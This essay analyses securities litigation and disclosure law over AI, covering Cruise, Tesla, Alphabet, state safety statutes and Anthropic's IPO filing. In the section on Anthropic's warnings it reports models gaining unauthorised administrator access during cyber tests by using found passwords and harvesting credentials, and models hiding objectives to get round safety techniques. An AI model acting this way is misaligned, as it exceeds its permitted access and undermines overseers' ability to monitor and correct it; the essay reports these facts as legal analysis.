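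*AI-related securities litigation* (2026), by the consulting firm Charles River Associates, counts 87 securities class actions filed between 2021 and March 2026 with at least one allegation about AI. The firm searched court dockets for terms such as "machine learning" and read the complaints it found. Investors filed 14 of these suits in 2021, 13 in 2022, 9 in 2023, 23 in 2024 and 21 in 2025, so the increase is smaller when measured from 2021 than from 2023.

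Other counts are lower. Shah, Riper and Nasta, in *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, found 51 suits from 2020 to 2025, 16 of them in 2025. They started mainly from a Stanford list and removed cases whose complaints made no specific allegation about AI. The D&O Diary (2026) counted 14 suits in 2025 and another 12 by mid-June 2026. Two defence lawyers, Jacobsen and Liu (2026), in *The rise of 'AI-washing' claims in securities class actions*, counted about 29 AI-washing suits in 2024 and 2025 combined. On any of the three full counts for 2025, AI suits made up 7 to 10 percent of the year's securities class actions.

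AI washing means overstating to investors what a company's AI is or can do. It is the most familiar accusation but not the most common in CRA's sample, where a suit can fall into several categories.

| What investors accused the company of | Suits (of 87) |
|---|---|
| Exaggerating demand for its AI, or the sales and profits from it | 67 |
| AI washing | 37 |
| Hiding its AI's limits, failures or delays | 25 |
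| Giving inadequate warnings about AI risks | 24 |
| Misdescribing its AI research or investment | 19 |
| Misreporting tests of its AI | 7 |
| Hiding the costs of AI | 6 |
| Hiding that it used AI | 1 |

Shah and colleagues classified 65 percent of their suits as AI washing, compared with 43 percent of CRA's. Much of the difference probably comes from labeling, because Shah and colleagues count false claims that AI increased a company's revenue as AI washing, while CRA puts most of those in the first row.

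The suits against well-known companies are mostly about money. Upstart, an online lender, lost about 95 percent of its peak value of $30.3 billion. Its investors say its AI system for approving loans needed people to step in and could not cope with rising interest rates. Investors in Oracle say it understated the cost of building data centres for AI. Investors in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, say it played down its dependence on a single data-centre supplier.

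Investors sued Microsoft in June 2026 over Copilot, its AI assistant. They say Microsoft hid Copilot's problems and the billions of dollars it would have to spend on them. They also say it did not disclose that its own flagship model ranked well below competitors' on benchmark tests. In October, an investor accused Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, of implying that Gemini 3.5 Pro was on track when its training results were disappointing, according to Law360's *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag*.

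In the Microsoft and Gemini suits, investors complain that a model was too weak or too late. A developer that held back a model because it failed a safety test could face a similar suit if it had told investors the launch was on schedule. It could avoid that by announcing the delay promptly, but the suits don't reward developers for such caution.

The SEC's first AI-washing cases were also about money. In March 2024 it accused two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, of claiming to use AI in ways they did not. The firms paid $400,000 in total. Neither was a large listed company, and the SEC relied on the law governing investment advisers.

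None of CRA's categories is about harm to people outside the company, though a few of the suits are. The only suit about hidden use of AI accuses CVS, which owns the health insurer Aetna, of secretly using algorithms to refuse elderly patients expensive care they needed after leaving hospital. Investors in Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners for the entrances of schools and stadiums, say that the scanners missed some weapons and that the published version of an outside test differed from the private one. In 2022 a student in Utica, New York, was stabbed with a knife that his school's Evolv scanner had failed to detect.

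Few of the AI suits have finished. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) reviewed the first nine rulings on motions to dismiss and found that judges had granted every motion at least in part. Shah and colleagues found eight settlements, with a median of about $4 million, compared with nearly $13 million for securities class actions in general.

TuSimple, a maker of self-driving trucks, agreed to pay $189 million, by far the largest of the eight settlements and more than two-thirds of their total. Its investors said it had overstated the safety of its trucks, one of which had swerved into a concrete barrier on an Arizona highway in April 2022. They also said it had hidden its dealings with a Chinese company, so one cannot tell from the settlement how much the safety claims alone were worth.

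### Cruise's robotaxis

General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In 2021 Cruise was valued at about $30 billion, more than half of GM's market value, and GM told investors Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade. Cruise's safety therefore mattered to GM's investors much as Zicam's safety mattered to Matrixx's.

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her and stopped. Then, with the woman still underneath, it began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging and told them the taxi had come to a complete stop. California suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, and Cruise recalled its fleet of 950 cars on November 8. GM's shares fell 2 to 5 percent on each of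 three pieces of bad news.

Two pension funds led a class action against GM, Cruise and six executives. In March 2025 Judge Shalina Kumar, in Michigan, dismissed much of it. She assessed the challenged statements by type in her opinion, published on FindLaw as *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation*.

The executives had often called the cars "fully driverless". The investors said this was false because Cruise employed about 1.5 workers per car, who stepped in every few miles. Kumar disagreed, concluding that a reasonable investor would have understood that people were still helping remotely. GM had explained that the phrase meant there was no driver in the car, and Cruise's safety report and the press had described the remote staff.

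Dan Ammann, then Cruise's chief executive, had gone further and said that the cars operated with "the human out of the loop". Kumar thought investors could take that to mean that nobody was helping the cars. But he dismissed the claim later in the same opinion, because nothing in the complaint connected Ammann to reports showing how often the staff intervened. Law360 wrongly reports that the claim survived.

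The investors did better with a technical term. Executives had described the cars as "Level 4", a grade in an engineering standard with five levels of automation. A Level 4 system must do all the driving itself in the conditions it was designed for and, if it can't continue, stop the car in a way that reduces the risk of a crash. The investors alleged that Cruise's remote staff directed the cars 2 to 4 percent of the time, and that cars regularly stalled in traffic and blocked emergency vehicles. Kumar held that these facts, if true, would mean the cars were not Level 4. Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) treats this as a warning that technical jargon can count against a company. "Level 4" sounds less reassuring than "fully driverless", but a court can check the facts against its published definition.

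The claim that would have mattered most to people on the streets failed. It concerned repeated statements by Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, that Cruise's cars were safer than a human driver. The investors described erratic braking and difficulty recognising children, and calculated that if everyone in the country crashed as often as Cruise's cars, drivers would hit more than 27 children a day. But they did not say how many children human drivers hit, so Judge Kumar could not tell whether Barra was wrong. Public crash statistics might have filled part of that gap, although they miss many minor collisions.

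Kumar then considered what each executive knew. Witnesses said Kyle Vogt, who succeeded Ammann, received calls about broken-down cars almost every night. He also saw monthly figures on remote assistance and heard about every serious safety risk. The chief operating officer, Gil West, saw many of the same reports. Barra chaired Cruise's board and received quarterly updates, but the investors could not show that the updates covered these failures. The "Level 4" claims therefore went ahead against Cruise, Vogt and West, but not against GM or its executives.

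Claims about the accident also survived against Cruise and Vogt. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate had reported that Vogt insisted on approving every video and media statement, and that he and other executives kept giving the incomplete account after learning of the dragging. Cruise argued that its comments to journalists had nothing to do with trading in GM's shares. Kumar answered that analysts would have used the comments to value GM, because Cruise was so important to it. So false statements by an unlisted AI company can support a suit by investors in its listed owner.

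Her reasoning about the investors' losses is less convincing. When Cruise recalled the cars, it said a similar collision might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Kumar repeated the investors' calculation that this meant 82 to 820 collisions a day, and inferred that the cars failed frequently. That calculation assumes 8.2 billion miles of driving a day, roughly what all American drivers cover together. Cruise's fleet had driven only about a million miles without safety drivers by April 2023, so a failure that rare might never have happened again. The other evidence of stalled cars is stronger, but there was little about it in the recall notice.

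Kumar dismissed GM from the case in February 2026. She had earlier let one group of claims against it continue, over statements that Cruise could already run a robotaxi business that earned revenue, without more research. According to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026), she accepted that GM and its executives had not made those statements. Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), by GM's lawyers, explains that the investors had conceded they were suing each defendant only over its own statements.

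The investors asked Kumar to certify a class at the end of May 2026, according to the chronology in Law360's *Shamoon,et al v. General Motors Company et al*, and Cruise was opposing the request in September. The remaining defendants are Cruise, which no longer runs robotaxis because GM stopped funding them in December 2024, and its former managers, so the investors may have trouble collecting even if they win.

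### Tesla's promises

Tesla sells cars that can steer, brake and change lanes on their own, but it tells drivers to pay attention at all times. Two Michigan pension funds led a class action over what Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said about this technology between 2019 and 2023.

Araceli Martínez-Olguín, a California judge, dismissed the suit in September 2024 but let the investors amend it (Stempel, 2024, *Judge Dismisses Shareholder Lawsuit Against Tesla, Musk Over Self-Driving Promises*). She treated Musk's launch dates as forecasts, which the 1995 act protects, and words such as "superhuman" as puffery. According to Jacobsen and Liu, she thought some other statements were definite enough to sue over, including one that the technology's safety "bears out in the statistics", but the investors still had to show that those statements were false.

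In December 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the investors' suit in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc*. The court read Musk's safety claims as comparing drivers who use Tesla's self-driving technology with drivers who don't, so evidence that the cars made mistakes on their own did not contradict them. Musk had also said the technology was "capable of zero intervention drives", meaning trips on which the driver never has to take over. But he had admitted that he still had to take over sometimes, so the court concluded that investors would not have thought the cars were fully autonomous. It also found that at least four of his eight predictions about timing were opinions, and that the investors had not shown he didn't believe them.

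The investors' evidence of what Musk knew was weak as well. He had boasted of being closely involved in the engineering, but they could not identify anything he had learned that showed his statements were false. One former employee said the department "absolutely" knew the statements were exaggerated, but the trial judge found this too vague. Musk had sold many shares, but only after the alleged truth came out, and he needed the cash to buy Twitter.

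Kumar had pointed to the same gap when Cruise's lawyers cited the Tesla ruling to her. The Cruise investors could name the databases, the monthly reports and the people who read them, and they had an investigator's account of what happened after the accident. Nobody had published a similar account of Musk's meetings.

| Statement | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Tesla: the technology is "superhuman" | Too vague |
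| Tesla: dates by which the cars would drive themselves | Protected as forecasts or sincere opinions |
| Tesla: safety "bears out in the statistics" | Definite enough, but not shown to be false |
| Tesla: "capable of zero intervention drives" | Not shown to be false |
| Cruise and GM: "fully driverless" | Not shown to be false, because it meant that nobody was in the driver's seat |
| GM: safer than a human driver | Not shown to be false, for lack of a comparison |
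| Cruise: "the human out of the loop" | Possibly misleading, but no evidence that the speaker knew |
| Cruise: "Level 4" | Can proceed against Cruise and two executives |
| Cruise: an account of the accident that left out the dragging | Can proceed against Cruise and its chief executive |

In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear a case alleging that Tesla misled investors about its self-driving technology (Mealey's (2026), *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*). Its decision in the case does not bind later courts, but Tesla is relying on it against a second group of investors, whose allegations the company calls "nearly identical" (Ruscoe (2026), *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*).

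Others had more success against Tesla than its shareholders did. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked car and killed a young woman standing beside it. Two weeks after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled customers. Drivers may take a product's name at face value, whereas courts assume investors have also read the warnings. The state also did not have to prove what Musk knew.

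### Google's training data

A derivative suit filed on November 11, 2026, accuses Alphabet's leaders of letting Google break the law to build its AI. According to *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026), shareholder Phil Rosen alleges in a 74-page complaint that Google trained its models on pirated books and on images, music and recorded voices used without permission, while telling investors that it practised "responsible AI". The 13 defendants include Pichai and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Rosen also says the board ignored red flags and exposed the company to a "tidal wave of litigation", according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. No court has tested these allegations, and Alphabet had not responded by the end of November.

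Rosen alleges that the board knowingly tolerated illegal acts, a claim that Delaware's rules on directors' duties favour over one that it took too much risk. His case is harder because the law was uncertain while Google was building its models. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco held that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Directors who believed that training was legal did not act in bad faith, even if a court later disagrees. That defence is weaker against the allegation about pirated books.

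The complaint also alleges that Alphabet overpaid when it spent $169.6 billion on its own shares between April 2023 and November 2025, because the market did not know about the legal risk. By the complaint's figures, Alphabet paid an average of about $148 a share. The shares were trading at roughly twice that by the end of the period, so Rosen will have to show that Alphabet would have paid even less if investors had known about the risk.

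A shareholder brought a similar case against Apple's directors and executives in August 2026, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*. Rosen's complaint relies on several suits that authors, musicians and voice actors have already filed over work Google allegedly took, but these plaintiffs would receive nothing if he won.

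## Securities claims over AI safety statements

The Cruise and Tesla investors sued over cars that anyone could watch in traffic, but outsiders can rarely watch a frontier developer test whether its models would help someone build a weapon. Investors who sued over a developer's safety claims would have to compare what the company published with what its staff knew.

### Frameworks and promises

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework describing how they test for severe risks and what they will do to limit them. They usually also publish a report with each new model, often called a system card, that lists the tests they ran and the results. Executives also talk about safety in interviews and essays. A company that sells shares to the public also has to describe its risks in a prospectus, the main part of its registration statement.

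A safety framework is mostly about the future, so it is harder to sue over than it looks. Anthropic (2026) describes its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary, and published a third version in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the new version broke promises that many people had relied on. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he called flexibility the new version's fundamental design principle.

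Even if he is right, investors would have a weak claim. A promise counts as a false statement only if the company did not intend to keep it at the time, and a company that announces a change of mind has not deceived people who buy shares afterwards. The wording also often commits the company to little. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic says it will publish regular risk reports, with some redactions, and aims to have outside experts review them. The policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own, as Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

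Statements about what a company has already done, such as "outsiders reviewed this report," are easier to test than statements about its aims. A statement like "we aim to have outsiders review our reports" can hardly be false.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model of that size, they must publish a report that summarises their catastrophic risk assessments and describes the role of outside evaluators. If they make a material change to the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.

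The law also forbids these developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, how they manage it, or whether they are following their frameworks. It excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation.

SB 53 addresses incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. It expressly excludes a fall in the value of shares from property damage. It therefore gives shareholders no claim of their own, but it does give them more statements to sue over under Rule 10b-5.

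New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) explains that it too requires a published framework and a report with each new model, and that a system card can serve as the report. Developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours (15 days in California), or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act forbids them to mislead the state in these reports.

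These laws partly fill the gap that *Macquarie* left for companies that say nothing. If a state requires a developer to describe its tests, a description that leaves out a bad result can be a half-truth. A developer that publishes no report breaks California's law, but it still hasn't told investors anything false.

Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, expect investors to compare what companies tell regulators with what they tell the market, as the Cruise investors did. They also point to a new Connecticut law that requires large developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of employees' anonymous reports about catastrophic risk. Executives who receive these summaries would find it hard to claim they didn't know about the reported risks, like the Massey directors who had agreed to receive accident reports.

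The firm advises companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public, because courts are less likely to measure it against a formal definition. This is sensible for avoiding lawsuits, but it would leave the public with statements nobody can check. Companies have a strong incentive to follow the advice, since a large investor suit could cost a developer thousands of times the maximum penalty in California.

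Breaking a state law about safety statements is not automatically securities fraud, because investors would still have to show that the false statement was material to them.

### Anthropic's warnings

Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) estimates that the risk factors took up about 30 percent of it. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk factors in Meta's filing ran to 15,600 words.

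Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights a warning that the models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. As a result, Anthropic may become less able to measure whether they behave as it intends. Anthropic also warned that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures, and that a harmful event could bring lawsuits and drive customers away.

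If an Anthropic model caused a disaster, the company's lawyers would probably begin by quoting the warnings in these pages. People who bought the shares could not say they hadn't been told about the danger. Such direct warnings also make it harder to argue that the share price assumed the models were safe.

A claim could survive if the company knew a specific fact that the warnings left out. Suppose a developer warns that its filters against misuse may fail, but has switched one off for a large customer. The warning is accurate, but an investor would assume the filters were on. Likewise, if a company said its staff had followed the safety framework and executives knew they had not, a warning that staff might not always follow it would not excuse the statement.

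The Ninth Circuit's rule against describing past events as mere possibilities applies in federal courts in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters. Much of the wording in Anthropic's SEC filing meets that rule. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes its admission that safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

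Other passages are less clear. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) describes one saying that AI models, including Anthropic's, "have shown or could show" strategic or self-protective behaviour. The passage does not identify a specific model, incident or test, so a reader cannot tell from it which behaviour has already occurred. But a judge would read it together with the rest of the filing, where Anthropic gives examples.

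Some critics think the filing plays down the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and tried to sound like a normal company. Courts sometimes find that a company misled investors by burying an important fact, but that would be hard to show here because Anthropic named the worst possible outcome in an unusually long section that newspapers covered within hours.

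### A safety threshold in a share offering

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company meets it if it observes or expects two years of normal progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

Anthropic said publicly in its August 2026 risk report that the pace of progress had not yet doubled. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under a doubling. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

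In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could share its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers.

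Anthropic was also revising what its registration statement said on this subject. In October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had happened before. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, noticed the new safety text among the quarterly accounts. On November 10 Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It also deleted a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

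The November 2 edit is the kind of correction the Ninth Circuit's rule calls for. It also came before the registration statement took effect. Section 11 applies to the statement as it stood at that point, so investors who bought in the offering cannot bring a Section 11 claim over the October wording.

An investor might still argue that the final version left out too much. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic could answer that it had disclosed its conclusion and the basis for it, and that the details would help competitors. METR had also published its doubts two weeks before the shares began trading, so investors could weigh both views. From what is public, Anthropic's answer seems stronger. It is harder to base a securities claim on the August report, since the company had no public shares then and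 its private estimate was below two.

It is also unclear whether the threshold was bad news for investors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. On that reading, a sign of danger is also a sign that the plan is working. The November 10 amendment proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Nine days later the shares sold for $83. Many things affect the price of an offering, but the announcement did not deter buyers.

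If investors like faster progress, a company that understated its progress would have made its shares look less valuable. Shareholders who sold for too little would then have a complaint, like those in *Basic v. Levinson*.

### Buyers in the offering

Section 11 is the easiest law to use against a developer that has just listed, because investors need not prove scienter.

Developers can make serious mistakes without noticing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic had not spotted earlier, in the automated classifiers it uses to detect dangerous requests. Anthropic disclosed the gap before it sold shares to the public. If another developer sold shares during a gap it hadn't noticed and told buyers that its filters were working, it would have no scienter under Rule 10b-5, but it could be liable under Section 11 if the error was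 material.

The difficulty is proving which shares the investor bought. The office messaging company Slack went public in 2019 by having existing owners sell their shares directly on the exchange, without selling new ones. About 118 million registered shares and 165 million unregistered ones could trade on the first day. Fiyyaz Pirani bought 30,000 shares that day and 220,000 later, and sued when the price fell. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that investors suing under Section 11 must show that their shares were registered under the registration statement they are challenging. Pirani could not show this, and the Ninth Circuit later ordered the dismissal of his case.

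Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 in its offering, and some investors bought others in a private placement at the same time. Investors who bought from the underwriters can easily trace their shares to the offering, while those who bought in the private placement cannot use Section 11. Tracing is harder for buyers on the exchange. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reported that staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day, so a member of the public who bought that morning might have got an employee's shares.

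Shares of the same class are interchangeable, and brokers hold them in bulk, so no record traces a particular share from the offering to later owners. Courts have not let investors rely on probability instead. In 2005 the Fifth Circuit rejected a claim by investors who had bought when about 99.85 percent of the shares in the market came from the offering. Tracing Anthropic's shares will become harder as insiders become free to sell more. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that insiders still hold billions of locked-up shares.

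Section 11 damages also exclude anything an investor paid above the offering price. The first trade on the exchange was at $111.50, and on November 20 the shares closed at $88.30. Someone who bought at the opening was down $23.20 a share, but even with perfect tracing could recover nothing under Section 11 unless the price fell below the $83 offering price. That investor would have to sue under Rule 10b-5 and prove scienter.

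### A skipped test

Suppose a listed AI developer is worth $500 billion, with 5 billion shares at $100 each. In its safety framework, the developer says it tests every model before release for the ability to help with cyberattacks. In late February a competitor launches a strong product. The developer responds by releasing its next model six weeks early, without the test.

| Date | Event | Share price afterwards |
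|---|---|---|
| March 2 | The head of safety emails the chief executive that the team skipped the cyberattack test. | $100 |
| March 10 | The chief executive tells analysts, "Every model we have released went through all our safety tests." | $100 |
| June 8 | Criminals use the model to shut down hospital computers in several states, and patients die. | $88 |
| June 11 | A newspaper publishes the email. | $84 |

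The investors' best evidence is the March 10 statement, which was specific and false. The framework is weaker evidence because the company can say it was describing a general practice that it intended to follow. The system card could also matter, because it might be a half-truth if it described the other tests in detail and left this one out.

Scienter is easy to show because the chief executive had the email eight days before speaking. If the head of safety had told nobody, the chief executive would have made an honest mistake, and a claim under Rule 10b-5 would probably fail. The investors also have to find the email. In this story a newspaper finds it, but without the leak they might have had to file a complaint with no evidence of what the chief executive knew.

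Materiality is harder to prove. Suppose the model had a 1 percent chance of causing such an attack if the company tested it first, and a 2 percent chance if it did not. The attack would cost the company $60 billion, or $12 a share. If the chief executive had told the truth, the extra percentage point of risk would have lowered the share price by 12 cents.

The early launch earned the company an extra $1 billion, or 20 cents a share. So skipping the test left its shareholders 8 cents a share better off on average. If the attack does another $200 billion of harm that the company never pays for, the public's expected loss from the decision was $2 billion, while shareholders' expected gain was $400 million.

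The company's lawyers would argue that no reasonable investor cares about 12 cents, and that many would have approved of the launch. The investors would reply that the chief executive had lied about breaking the law, since California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Their argument would be strongest if banks and hospitals had bought the model because of the tests, and a tenth of them would have left on learning the truth, because the company would then have lost a lot of revenue. Their case would then be much like the one investors brought over Zicam, the cold remedy.

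The link to a trade is easy to show, because the chief executive was talking to stock analysts. To show reliance, the investors would use the presumption from *Basic* and argue that the lie kept the price from falling. The fact that the price did not move on March 10 would not rebut this argument. The *Goldman* ruling would not help the company much either, because the statement and the email were both specific and about the same test.

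The last question is how much the investors lost because of the lie. Suppose people bought a billion shares between March 10 and June 8 and still held them on June 11.

- If the court awards only the extra 12 cents that they paid, they get $120 million.
- If it awards the $4 fall when the email came out, they get $4 billion.
- If it adds the $12 fall on the day of the attack, they get $16 billion.

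The company would argue that even the $4 was too much. By June 11 the email was evidence in lawsuits over a real disaster, whereas in March it would only have revealed a slightly higher risk of one. In the Fifth Circuit, a class would have little chance of recovering the $12.

This suit would probably survive a motion to dismiss and settle for far less than $4 billion.

Suppose the chief executive had instead said on March 10, "We released this model without our cyberattack test, because we could not afford to wait," and the same attack had followed in June. People who bought after March 10 would have no claim, because the company told them the truth. California could still penalise the developer for not following its framework, but for no more than $1 million per violation.

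### Harm greater than the company's value

Shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, and insurance may not cover the harm beyond that. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that a catastrophic AI incident would be too large for any single insurer, and perhaps for the whole industry, to cover.

If the victims' claims bankrupted a developer, its defrauded investors would rank behind the victims and other creditors, because American bankruptcy law gives a claim for fraud in the purchase of ordinary shares the same priority as the shares themselves. The investors might still collect from the directors' insurers or, after a recent offering, from the underwriting banks. In the invented case above, an attack that did $1 trillion of harm could leave the investors with a strong claim that nobody could pay.

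Share prices are even less informative about human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan. An investor who believes that has no reason to pay less for an AI company than for a supermarket, because extinction would make the shares of both worthless. A false statement that made extinction seem less likely might not affect the price, in which case the investors it deceived could not show a loss. Securities suits are therefore least able to address extinction, the largest risk in Anthropic's prospectus.

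### Regulating AI through disclosure

Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, says Anthropic's prospectus covers the risks AI poses to its shareholders but leaves out the risks to everyone else. He proposes that the company file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". He bases this on the fact that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law already requires to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects.

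Chakravorti compared Anthropic's prospectus with a register of 103 AI harms that he and Oxfam compiled. He found one mention of people's overreliance on AI and none of the loss of skills. In the new statement, the company would have to say who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He thinks shareholders need to know this too, because customers may gain less from AI once they count the cost of checking it.

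In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended smaller changes, under which companies would define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it and report its material effects on their business. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, was sceptical, because existing rules already require companies to disclose what is material. The committee's proposal would help investors judge companies that use AI, but it is not aimed at dangers to the public.

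The Anthropic offering provides some evidence for the idea. Zinner found no separate announcement of the threshold decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who wanted to know about this important safety judgement had to read a securities filing. Within 15 days, the company also changed a warning that a failure could happen into an admission that one had happened. Outsiders cannot tell whether fear of liability, questions from the SEC or a routine update prompted these changes.

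The objections to this approach are substantial. A developer could fully disclose a reckless release and still go ahead with it, like the company that admits its plant is leaking. Long disclosures are also hard to use. Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's filing closely, called such documents mostly repetitious boilerplate with a few parts that matter. Candour may also expose companies to lawsuits. Chakravorti notes Anthropic's warning that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

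Strauss's proposal that companies estimate the chance of a catastrophe would be especially hard to apply to AI. If Amodei put his estimate of 10 to 25 percent in a prospectus, investors could sue only by showing that he did not believe it or had no reasonable basis for it, and there is no record of past extinctions to check it against. Disclosure works better for facts such as which tests a company ran, who reviewed them and what it did about the failures. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already require some of that, and regulators can enforce them whether or not the share price moved.

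### Suits that do not need shareholders

Public authorities and campaigners have started to sue developers directly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states.

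Like Massachusetts in its case against Exxon, these states are suing mainly over what a company told its customers. They do not need an investor who lost money, which matters because OpenAI has no public shares. They can also ask a court to change how the product works, whereas investors in a class action normally get only money.

On November 12, a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

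Those warnings would help the same companies defend themselves against their investors, who could hardly claim they weren't told of the danger. In the nonprofits' case, the warnings are evidence that the companies knew of the danger and carried on. But private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must show that they have themselves lost money or property, which is difficult when the worst harm has not happened yet. The nonprofits are also asking one state judge to stop an industry that Congress has so far chosen not to stop.

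## Suits against AI developers' directors, and terms that block shareholder suits

The nonprofits in San Francisco may struggle to show that the developers have caused them any loss. Shareholders avoid that problem if they bring an oversight claim, which accuses a developer's directors of failing to monitor the dangers of its models. In Delaware, where Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, a shareholder needs only one share to sue, but must have owned it at the time of the directors' failure. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, now lets a company require shareholders to own billions of dollars' worth of stock before they can bring such a claim.

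### Which law a developer might break

A company that sells little besides AI models depends on their safety much as Blue Bell depended on clean ice cream. Alphabet could answer that it has many other businesses. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, an article about AI that improves itself, argues that this answer fails when the same AI maintains the code behind every product, because a fault would spread to all of them at once. The article acknowledges that no court has yet treated AI safety as mission critical.

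Shareholders would then face the same problem as in the SolarWinds suit, which failed partly because oversight claims rarely succeed unless the company broke a law. Until recently, American law did not require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities. A board that released a model after hearing that it might help criminals attack hospitals was taking a business risk, even though most of the danger was to people outside the company.

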